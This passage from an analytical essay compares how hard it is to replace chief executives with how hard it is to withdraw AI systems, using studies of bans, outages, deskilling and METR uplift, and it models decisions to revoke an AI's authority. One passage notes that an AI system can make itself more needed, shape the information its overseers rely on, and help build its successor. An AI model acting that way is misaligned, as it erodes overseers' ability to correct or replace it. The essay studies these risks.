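But the $1 billion is the part of boards' reluctance to dismiss chief executives that real costs cannot explain. Taylor suggests that directors dislike the stress of a dismissal, do not want to lose a friend or business ally, or care too little about the owners. A board would behave the same way if it overestimated the loss from a replacement by $1 billion. In the published abstract, Taylor refers to a "perceived turnover cost". The model can estimate how reluctant boards are, but it can't distinguish mistaken directors from self-interested ones.

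Directors may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive even when they would privately welcome a change. In the model in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, a chief executive who survives a vote can punish the directors who voted for dismissal, so a director who expects the dismissal vote to fail has a reason to support the incumbent.

Some reluctance to dismiss chief executives may also benefit shareholders. Taylor points out that a friendly board can help to attract a talented chief executive, and fewer people would want the job if boards dismissed leaders more readily. He cites earlier research which found that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another firm, the new firm is 90% smaller. Fisman and colleagues, in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, found evidence that protecting boards from shareholders can improve decisions about dismissals, which would mean that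 shareholders sometimes press boards to remove the wrong people.

The estimates also depend on which departures count as dismissals, since many people who resign "to pursue other interests" had little choice. In *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, Remesal (2018) used a model to infer which departures poor results had caused, rather than classifying them in advance. For American chief executives appointed between 1993 and 2013, he estimated a replacement cost of 3.4% of the firm's assets, or $64 million for the median firm. Relative to assets, that is about half of Taylor's estimate. Among small firms, those with more independent boards had higher replacement costs, the opposite of what entrenchment would produce. Remesal suggests that small firms may lack suitable successors.

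Taylor's most surprising estimate is that the cost of entrenchment was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, so these boards were dismissing chief executives about as often as the owners should have wanted. The Stanford survey covered much the same group of companies, and its directors could think of fewer than four equally good people. Directors there may exaggerate how scarce talent is and still act sensibly when a leader does badly. However, Taylor's data end in 2006, eleven years before the survey.

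### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang's resignation and return at Nvidia seem to offer a direct measure of what investors thought one chief executive was worth, because they priced the company without him and then with him again within eleven days. The first large sale happened before most people had finished reading the news. d'Assier (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the founder put*, reports that the shares fell by as much as 14% at the opening on 12 November and closed down 4.3%. Early that morning, ABC News was already reporting a fall of only about 5%.

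| Date | News | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns; finance chief Colette Kress takes over temporarily | Down as much as 14%, closing down 4.3% |
| 17 November | Chairman says the board does not intend to bring him back | Continue to slide afterwards |
| 22 November (Sunday) | President Trump says he hopes the board will rehire Huang | Market closed |
| 23 November | Board reinstates Huang | Up more than 31% |

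Hong (2026) reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's value rose from roughly $3 trillion to about $4 trillion on the day Huang returned. According to d'Assier, this recovered nearly all the value lost since his resignation, so Nvidia must also have been worth about $4 trillion before he resigned. These round numbers yield at least six different estimates of Huang's value to the company.

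| Basis of the estimate | Movement | Implied value of Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price on the morning he resigned | −14% | $560 billion |
| Closing price on the day he resigned | −4.3% | $170 billion |
| Whole fall up to 20 November | −25% | $1,000 billion |
| Day he returned, with no adjustment | +31.5% | $945 billion |
| The same, minus the rise in the Nasdaq Composite | +25 points | $750 billion |
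| The same, if Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the Nasdaq | +18.5 points | $555 billion |

The figures could differ this much even if investors had not changed their minds about Huang, because a share price reacts only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated* (Bomey, 2026) links to an 8 November report on the matter that led to the resignation, so some investors must already have thought by 12 November that he might go. Others may have expected him to come back.

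Suppose investors always believed that Nvidia was worth $600 billion more with Huang than without him. Nvidia's market value would then move by $600 billion times the change in the probability that he would lead the company in the long run.

| News | Chance that Huang leads the company, before and after | Change in Nvidia's value |
|---|---|---|
| He resigns | 60% to 30% | −$180 billion |
| The board rules out his return | 30% to 10% | −$120 billion |
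| The board reinstates him | 10% to 95% | +$510 billion |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how a modest fall and a huge rise can come from the same opinion of one person.

D'Assier suggests that investors may now expect powerful supporters to rescue an important founder. He calls this a "founder put", after the put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses by guaranteeing a sale price. If investors count on a rescue, a founder's departure will lower the share price by less than the loss they would expect from replacing the founder. The shares kept falling after the board had ruled out Huang's return, which fits this idea. But technology shares were falling generally at the time, and d'Assier acknowledges that a single episode is not conclusive.

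Investors were also reacting to Huang's political backing, since the board said it had acted after input from senior government officials. Such support is valuable to a company whose chip exports need government approval, and some of that value might have lasted under another chief executive. Trump's appeal came on a Sunday, so Monday's price also included the reaction to it.

The wider market also rebounded, which makes Nvidia's rise even harder to interpret. By noon on the day of Huang's return, the Nasdaq 100 had gained 6.8% and the S&P 500 nearly 5%. The market might have rebounded without him, in which case some of Nvidia's gain had nothing to do with him. But if his return caused the rebound, subtracting the market's rise from Nvidia's would remove part of his effect.

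Other chipmakers' shares cannot show what Nvidia's would have done without news of his resignation, because competitors may gain when Nvidia is in trouble. AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 18% in the week he resigned, which d'Assier takes as a sign that investors saw the resignation as Nvidia's problem and not the industry's.

None of these figures measures how well Nvidia operated without Huang. He was away for eleven days, and one of his senior colleagues temporarily replaced him. The results that the company presented on 17 November covered a quarter in which he was still in charge. The board had hired Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor but reinstated him before naming one, so investors' forecasts of how the company would do without him were never tested.

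OpenAI's board also reversed itself after removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft moved to hire him. A successor might have had to run a company with hardly any staff, so the replacement loss could have been enormous even if the successor had been as capable as Altman. In such a case, a widespread belief that a leader is indispensable can help make it true.

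### Comparing the beliefs with the measurements

| Belief | Nearest measurement | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four people could do the job as well | None, because nobody has counted the people who could | No |
| The chief executive accounts for 40% of performance | CEO effect | Only if directors meant a share of unusual results, over a known number of years |
| Boards act as if a replacement cost $1.3 billion | The real cost of $300 million in the same model | Yes, but the excess may reflect directors' interests and not their beliefs |
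| Share-price reactions to sudden deaths | Later changes in the same firms' profits | Yes, more reliably for their order than for their size |
| Nvidia's share-price movements | None, because Huang returned | No |

The fourth comparison is the strongest, and it is fairly favourable to investors. In Jenter and colleagues' sample of sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of only about 1% over four days, so investors evidently do not regard chief executives in general as indispensable. The price reactions at individual firms also predicted whether profits would later rise or fall, which suggests that investors can tell some of the valuable chief executives from the rest.

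Investors could still exaggerate the differences between chief executives. Suppose the deaths of three chief executives lower their firms' share prices by 12%, 6% and 0%, and the real losses turn out to be 6%, 3% and 0%. Investors have ranked the losses correctly but doubled their size. Their estimates would pass a test of whether price reactions predict profits. The steep falls in share prices at small firms may be a similar exaggeration, since those firms' profits then held up as well as those of larger ones.

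The evidence looks worse for boards than for investors, at least outside the largest companies. Share prices tended to rise when old and long-serving leaders died, yet boards had kept those leaders in place. The directors may have overestimated what the company would lose by replacing them, or they may have judged the loss correctly but avoided an unpleasant decision.

A board is most likely to overestimate a leader who has just had several outstanding years if it has not seriously looked at anyone else. The directors then tend to give the leader too much credit for the results and to know too little about possible successors. After a disastrous year they tend to give the leader too much blame, and may be too quick to dismiss someone who was merely unlucky.

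## What has happened when AI systems were taken away

AI systems, like chief executives, sometimes disappear without warning. A government may ban one, a provider's servers may fail, or a company may retire an old model. How much users lose depends on whether another AI system or people take over the work. It also depends on the date, because AI systems have improved and people have come to rely on them so quickly that a loss measured in 2023 is little guide to the loss today.

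### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Austrian, French and Spanish users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The study covers over 36,000 users, 23% of whom produced something on an average day. In Italy, this share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. The only clear loss was in routine work. An Italian user's daily chance of resolving a reported fault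 or request fell by 0.45 points, from an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers became more productive. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely than usual to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down, though it may just have been distracting them. These results are fragile, because the first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a short-lived fall in output.

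*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, comparing 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italians' output fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Output fell most among less experienced programmers, who had seemed to benefit in the first few days. They may have spent those days finishing work that was already well advanced, so that the loss appeared only later.

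The 6.4% is an average over all Italian users, including those who never used ChatGPT. If one in four had been using it and the others were unaffected, those who had been using it would have lost about 26% of their output on average.

Some of the work may have moved to other AI systems rather than back to people. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians suddenly made more use of tools that hide a user's location, which allowed them to get around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether switching systems or getting around the ban had affected their results, and concluded that neither had changed them much. If they are right, most of the work went back to people, and the loss was modest. But ChatGPT in 2023 mainly answered questions and suggested pieces of code, whereas current systems can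 carry out whole projects.

### Outages

A short outage resembles a chief executive's hospital stay, because users expect the same system to return. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude began failing at 14:00 UTC. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), existing conversations mostly worked again after 36 minutes, but a second fault stopped many people from signing in or starting new work. Most services had recovered by 14:59.

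An hour without Claude does little harm if the work can wait. A programmer may go to a meeting and still finish the code that evening, so the outage wouldn't appear even in daily output figures. A company that uses Claude to answer customer calls would lose that hour's calls unless it had staff or another system ready. Neither case shows the effect of a month without Claude, just as the Danish firms that coped with a chief executive's four-day hospital stay might not have coped with a permanent departure.

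A rival AI system, the obvious stand-in, may be down at the same time. Lyon (2026) reported in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* that on 3 September 2026 users complained that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all failing. Anyone who had planned to switch suppliers may have had to wait or do the work themselves.

Suppose two suppliers' AI systems are each unavailable 1% of the time. Both will be down for less than an hour a year if their failures are independent, but for about 44 hours if half of each system's downtime overlaps with the other's. A company that needs an answer every minute should therefore consider how often its suppliers fail together, as well as how good the second one is.

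Researchers have also asked knowledge workers to keep diaries while going without AI (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). Diaries can show which tasks become difficult, but they don't measure how much an employer loses.

### Retired models and rejected suppliers

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

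Users who lost GPT-4o could still use another AI, its successor, so the protests show how much some people valued one model over another, not how much they valued AI as a whole. The protests also overstate how attached users in general were to GPT-4o, because they came from the people who cared most. The 0.1% figure understates that attachment, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it deliberately. Even so, most people evidently accepted the replacement after using it for a few months.

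The American government tried to drop an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to how well its product worked. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks, so the government was planning to replace one AI system with another rather than return the work to people.

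The order allowed the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase Anthropic out, which roughly indicates how long the government expected a changeover to take, even with other capable models for sale. An equally good replacement can still take months to install, because much of the delay comes from tasks such as getting security approvals, adapting software built for the old model and retraining staff who are used to how the old model behaves.

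### Whether people can still do the work

Returning work to people is harder if they are out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem among doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

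*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. Before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

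The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It may also have had other causes, such as the seasonal changes and differences between patients that the review mentions, because the researchers did not assign AI at random. For example, doctors might have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if nobody had lost skill.

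If the doctors did lose skill, the loss from removing AI would be larger than the gain from introducing it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 32% with it, and in 22% if it is later taken away. Introducing AI raised the detection rate by four percentage points, but removing it would lower the rate by ten. A hospital that used the original gain to estimate the loss would underestimate it by more than half, at least until the doctors regained their skill.

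The benefit of the AI is itself uncertain. Randomised trials found that it helped doctors detect more growths, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on this. If the AI adds little, a hospital that removes it is worse off mainly because its doctors lost some skill while using it, and they may regain that skill with practice.

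Learning with AI may have the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that beginners who trained with an AI aid did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without one. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result. Still, an aid could plausibly teach beginners where to look while making experienced doctors less watchful.

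People can also lose the benefit of an AI without becoming worse than they were before. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity when they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

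In all three studies, people rather than another AI system took over the work. A hospital that replaced one detection aid with another would need to worry about its doctors' unaided skill only if both failed.

### What programmers believed and what METR measured

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when programmers have to do some tasks without AI. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, so they did about half the tasks without it.

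The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They thought losing AI would slow them down, but on these tasks it would have cut a 119-minute job to about 100 minutes, a saving of about 16%.

METR's first trial is the clearest case of people overestimating how much they would lose without AI, but it covered a small group using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together did over 800 tasks. AI seemed to be saving time in the results published the following February (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant.

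The true savings were probably larger, because the programmers' beliefs about AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

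A trial can miss the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take two hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 44 hours with AI and 80 without, so AI cuts the total by 45%. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Later in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer about speed was three times. METR expects answers about speed to be higher because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very useful, such as making an elaborate display of data that nobody needed.

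The median worker also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR calls this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, and an AI model had estimated the salaries. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

### Stronger systems and heavier reliance

Reliance on AI has grown so fast that today's replacement loss cannot be estimated from the early findings. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code, according to The Decoder. By mid-2026, the company's leaders put the share at over 90%, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that, compared with the years before coding agents, the amount of code per person was 2.5 times as high in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026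 and eight times in the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β is a half and AI helps only with coding, eight times the code raises research output by √8, or 2.8 times. But AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a figure Kwa takes from rough data in the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is 4.4 times. Allowing also for AI being less helpful with important code than with trivial code, he then gets an increase in research output of 1.8 to 2.1 times.

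Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree. The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic staff gave a median estimate of four times in a March 2026 survey, though the company thinks the true figure is lower. People again seem to believe in a larger gain than the evidence supports, but this time both figures are large and positive.

If AI multiplies a person's output by U, and that person would return to their old level without it, the share of output lost is

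1 − 1 ÷ U.

| Estimate | Multiple of output without AI | Output lost if people worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of value | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers | 2.5 | 60% |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | 4 | 75% |

Estimates of the loss from removing AI differ less than estimates of the gain from having it. The multiple estimated by Anthropic's staff is 60% higher than Kwa's, but the loss it implies is only a quarter larger. The loss could be greater at first if people are out of practice or don't understand code that AI wrote. It could also be smaller, because people would drop the least useful work first.

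A company's overall progress depends less on AI than its researchers' output does, since progress also depends on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic without AI would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace, or about 40% more slowly than it did.

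That figure is very uncertain. METR's estimate of the current pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the loss would be between 7% and 52%. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

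All these estimates compare AI with no AI, but an organisation that stops using one system can usually give the work to another. The closest measurement of what is lost by switching comes from a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Someone who went back to the older model would therefore take about 80% longer to get the same result on this task.

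However, a company could replace its model with a current rival instead of an older model. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. A company that lost either could switch to the other. It would probably lose much less from the difference in ability than the pilot suggests, though it would still have to pay for the changeover.

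Many organisations also still have people who could take back some of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard the institute expects of its employees. As long as that is true, employers have a reason to keep staff who understand the work well enough to correct the models' mistakes.

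## How a wrong estimate of replacement cost distorts the decision to revoke an AI

An overseer who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system has to compare two amounts before revoking its authority. One is the expected harm that revocation would avoid. This is p × H, where H is the size of the possible harm and p is how much revocation lowers the chance of it. The other is the replacement loss, L. An overseer who wants the best result on average should revoke when

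p × H > L.

Suppose engineers discover that the AI system controlling a company's payments has a flaw with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so p × H is $200 million. Replacing the system with a rival that lacks the flaw would cost $100 million, so the company would gain $100 million on average by switching. But if its managers believe replacement would cost $300 million, they will keep the faulty system.

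They could easily arrive at $300 million by imagining the company with no AI at all instead of with the rival system, much as investors confuse the value of a particular chief executive with the value of having one.

An overestimate does harm only if it changes the decision. Managers who expected a loss of $150 million would still revoke. If p × H were $1 billion, even those who expected to lose $300 million would revoke. Likewise, the boards in Taylor's model made the wrong decision only when the gain from a dismissal was between its real cost of $300 million and the $1.3 billion they acted on.

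The successor affects p as well as L. If the rival system had a 1.5% chance of causing the same damage, switching would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. Switching would avoid $50 million of expected harm but cost $100 million, so the company should keep its current system.

Underestimating L can be disastrous. Suppose a hospital group's AI system reads scans and decides which patients need urgent treatment, and the expected harm from a fault in it is again $200 million. The managers think returning the work to doctors would cost $50 million, because doctors did it five years ago, so they revoke the AI's authority. But most of those doctors have left and the others are out of practice. Late diagnoses and cancelled operations bring the real loss to $2 billion, ten times the expected harm the managers wanted to avoid.

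The average net loss from wrongly keeping a system is p × H − L, which can never exceed p × H, while the loss from wrongly revoking it is L − p × H, which has no such limit. Revoking can still be the more cautious choice, because p × H can be enormous when a system has wide authority, and some harms are permanent, whereas an organisation can often restore a system it withdrew by mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

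### What a trial withdrawal is worth

Overseers who do not know L can estimate it by withdrawing the system temporarily or from part of the organisation. Suppose p × H is $200 million and L is equally likely to be $100 million or $900 million. The average, $500 million, exceeds p × H, so an overseer who cannot tell which figure is right should keep the system.

| Real replacement loss | Best decision | Gain compared with keeping the system |
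|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Revoke | $100 million |
| $900 million | Keep | None |

A test that revealed the real loss would let the overseer revoke in the first case and keep the system in the second. The expected gain is half of $100 million, or $50 million. If the test costs $5 million, the expected net gain is $45 million.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer with probability a, then after a result that points to the low loss, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

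100 × a + 900 × (1 − a).

This is below $200 million only if a is more than 87.5%. A less accurate test is worthless here, because the overseer should keep the system whatever the result.

| Chance that the test is right | Expected loss after a "low" result | Net value of a $5 million test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $45 million |
| 95% | $140 million | $25 million |
| 90% | $180 million | $5 million |
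| 80% | $260 million | −$5 million |

The evidence on executives suggests that a trial of a day or two may make L look too small, because organisations often cope with a short absence, as Danish firms did when their leaders spent only a few days in hospital. A trial in which nobody takes over the work can make L look too large, because it measures the effect of absence rather than of replacement. Overseers therefore need to put the intended successor in charge and continue the trial until postponed work falls due.

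A planned trial is also a poor guide to an emergency, because advance notice makes a change less disruptive, as it seems to have done when Italian executives retired. An overseer who might have to shut down an AI system overnight should withdraw it at short notice at least once, in a part of the organisation where a failure would do limited damage.

Trials can also reduce the loss they measure, because staff get practice and managers find out which passwords, records and instructions are missing. If fixing these problems cut a $900 million loss to $150 million, revocation would become worthwhile in the example above.

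### Where the comparison with chief executives breaks down

The researchers studied human executives, so applying their findings to AI systems is an inference. A comment in *rohinmshah s shortform*, a thread on an AI forum, makes a similar comparison with ordinary employees. It likens training an AI to hiring a worker who comes with ten thousand copies, all of whom think fifty times faster than everyone else. In the comment, the worker is otherwise like any other, but AIs and employees also differ in other ways that matter for revocation.

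When a chief executive leaves, the finance director and the division heads are still there, but copies of one AI model may be doing all of these jobs. A flaw in one copy is usually in every copy, so a company that finds one may have to withdraw them all at once. Adding up the losses from withdrawing one copy at a time would then give far too low an estimate, because the remaining copies cover for the missing one. A trial in a single branch would also underestimate the loss, because that branch can get help from branches that still have the system.

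Copying also makes some replacements easier, because one good replacement model can fill every vacant post, while a talented executive can run only one company. A company can run the new model beside the old one for weeks and compare their work, which no board can do with two chief executives. L may therefore be smaller for an AI system than for an executive if a good substitute exists, and much larger if none does.

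**An empty role.** Companies whose chief executives die almost always appoint another, so the small average fall in share prices after these deaths doesn't measure what an empty post would cost. An overseer who stops trusting one AI system may have the same doubts about every system that could replace it, especially if they all had similar training. The work must then go back to people or stop. At the imaginary ferry company, having nobody in the post cost fifty times as much as replacing the chief executive.

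**Growing reliance.** Many organisations give AI systems more work every year, whereas a chief executive's job stays much the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skills it requires, making the switch more likely and more necessary. L can therefore start to rise before the AI system takes over the work.

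If L starts at $100 million and grows by 50% a year while p × H stays at $200 million, revocation stops being worthwhile after about 20 months. Managers who put off the decision for two years would be right to keep the system, because L would have reached $225 million. But p × H may also grow as the system gains authority, so overseers need to re-estimate both amounts periodically.

Keeping people in practice insures the company against this growth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will have to withdraw the system in three years, whatever the cost. By then L would be about $338 million, compared with $100 million if enough staff had kept their skills. Avoiding a 10% chance of losing the extra $238 million is worth about $24 million, so the company should be willing to spend up to about $8 million a year on keeping them in practice.

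An AI system can affect how much it is needed, as executives do through manager-specific investments. Its overseers may also rely on it for information they need to judge it, such as how long a changeover would take. It may even help build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic says Claude speeds up the development of the next model.

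Overseers can limit this influence by asking people, or a system from another supplier, to estimate L. They can also check whether a successor can do the work using only the records the present system has left.

**Harm to outsiders.** A company's owners bear much of the damage that a bad chief executive does, and the board acts for them. The damage from an AI system's mistakes may fall mostly on other people. If the payments company would bear only a fifth of the $10 billion of damage, its own expected harm is $40 million. That is less than the $100 million it would lose by switching, so it would keep the dangerous system even if it knew L exactly. A law that made the company pay for all the damage could solve this problem.

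### Single commands and open-ended authority

How hard an AI system is to withdraw may also depend on the kind of authority it has. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "genies" from "sovereigns". A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue very long-range aims. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that a sovereign need not rule anybody, and that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own initiative would count as one.

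A genie gives its overseer regular opportunities to stop using it. A company that tells an AI system to negotiate one contract can give the next contract to somebody else. If it has told the system to manage all its suppliers for as long as it sees fit, revocation will interrupt negotiations, promises and plans that perhaps only the system fully understands. The successor has to take over this unfinished business, which adds to L.

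But the guide also notes that the difference between the two is small. A company that gives a genie a thousand commands a day may depend on it as heavily as on a sovereign. A system that waits for commands also needs people present to give instructions and approve actions, which could make it too slow to compete with more independent systems.

Regular approval may catch fewer mistakes than it seems to. A genie can describe its plan before acting, but if the plan is complicated, it has to leave out most of the details. According to the guide, an AI that misunderstands what people value may not know which details would alarm them. People could then approve one command after another without seeing any reason to revoke its authority.

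### How revocation could become unaffordable

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control over its future through many small decisions to rely on AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

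Citizens have influence partly because their governments would lose a lot by doing without them. AI could make this replacement loss small. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens and might no longer need their cooperation.

Competition may also lead managers to give up control that they would prefer to keep, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster. As companies that depend on AI grow richer, they can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

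Under the revocation rule, each company might be right, for itself, to keep its AI system. Suppose a company would lose $300 million by withdrawing its system, including $250 million from customers moving to competitors. If p × H is $200 million, the company should keep the system. But if all the companies in the industry withdrew their systems together, customers would have nowhere else to go and each company would lose only $50 million. A government could therefore make revocation worthwhile for each company by requiring it of all of them, although they could then no longer borrow experienced staff or working systems from one another.

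*Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical argument and does not measure how fast influence is passing from people to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and people might withdraw many AI systems while they still could. But if reliance on AI had already grown a great deal, an underestimate of L would do the most damage during such a sudden withdrawal.

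### The dispute over lasting delegation

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually hand major decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

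Supporters of lasting delegation often start with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show these are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They apply the same reasoning to systems that cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person could. For such systems, L includes lives as well as money. If an AI system prevents 10,000 deaths a year that people would not have prevented, a government that withdraws it for a year needs a reason strong enough to justify 10,000 deaths.

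*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its aims fully matched theirs, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. On this view, people who overruled such an AI would usually make things worse, even by their own standards.

The power to revoke can be dangerous. A genie obeys whoever commands it, so a tyrant could do terrible things with one. *Superintelligence 15* gives this dependence on a single person as one reason genies are not obviously safer than sovereigns. A country that keeps people in charge may also fall behind one that does not. Mills reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

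These arguments have to outweigh the value of being able to change one's mind. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a trusted system will turn out to threaten $1 trillion of harm, and that revoking it would prevent the harm but cost $100 billion. The ability to revoke is worth 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion. But a 9% chance that people would panic and revoke a safe system, also at a cost of $100 billion, would cancel that benefit.

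The case for giving up this ability therefore depends on people being very sure that the system is safe, or on there being serious drawbacks to keeping the ability. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented to its rule. Self-driving cars do little to answer either question. Researchers can compare millions of their trips with trips by human drivers, and a city can take the cars off the road if they start to fail, but nobody can compare a society run by AI with the same society run by people. A good safety record supports leaving a system in charge, but it is a much weaker reason for giving up the power to remove it.

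Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it carry out particular tasks. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026).

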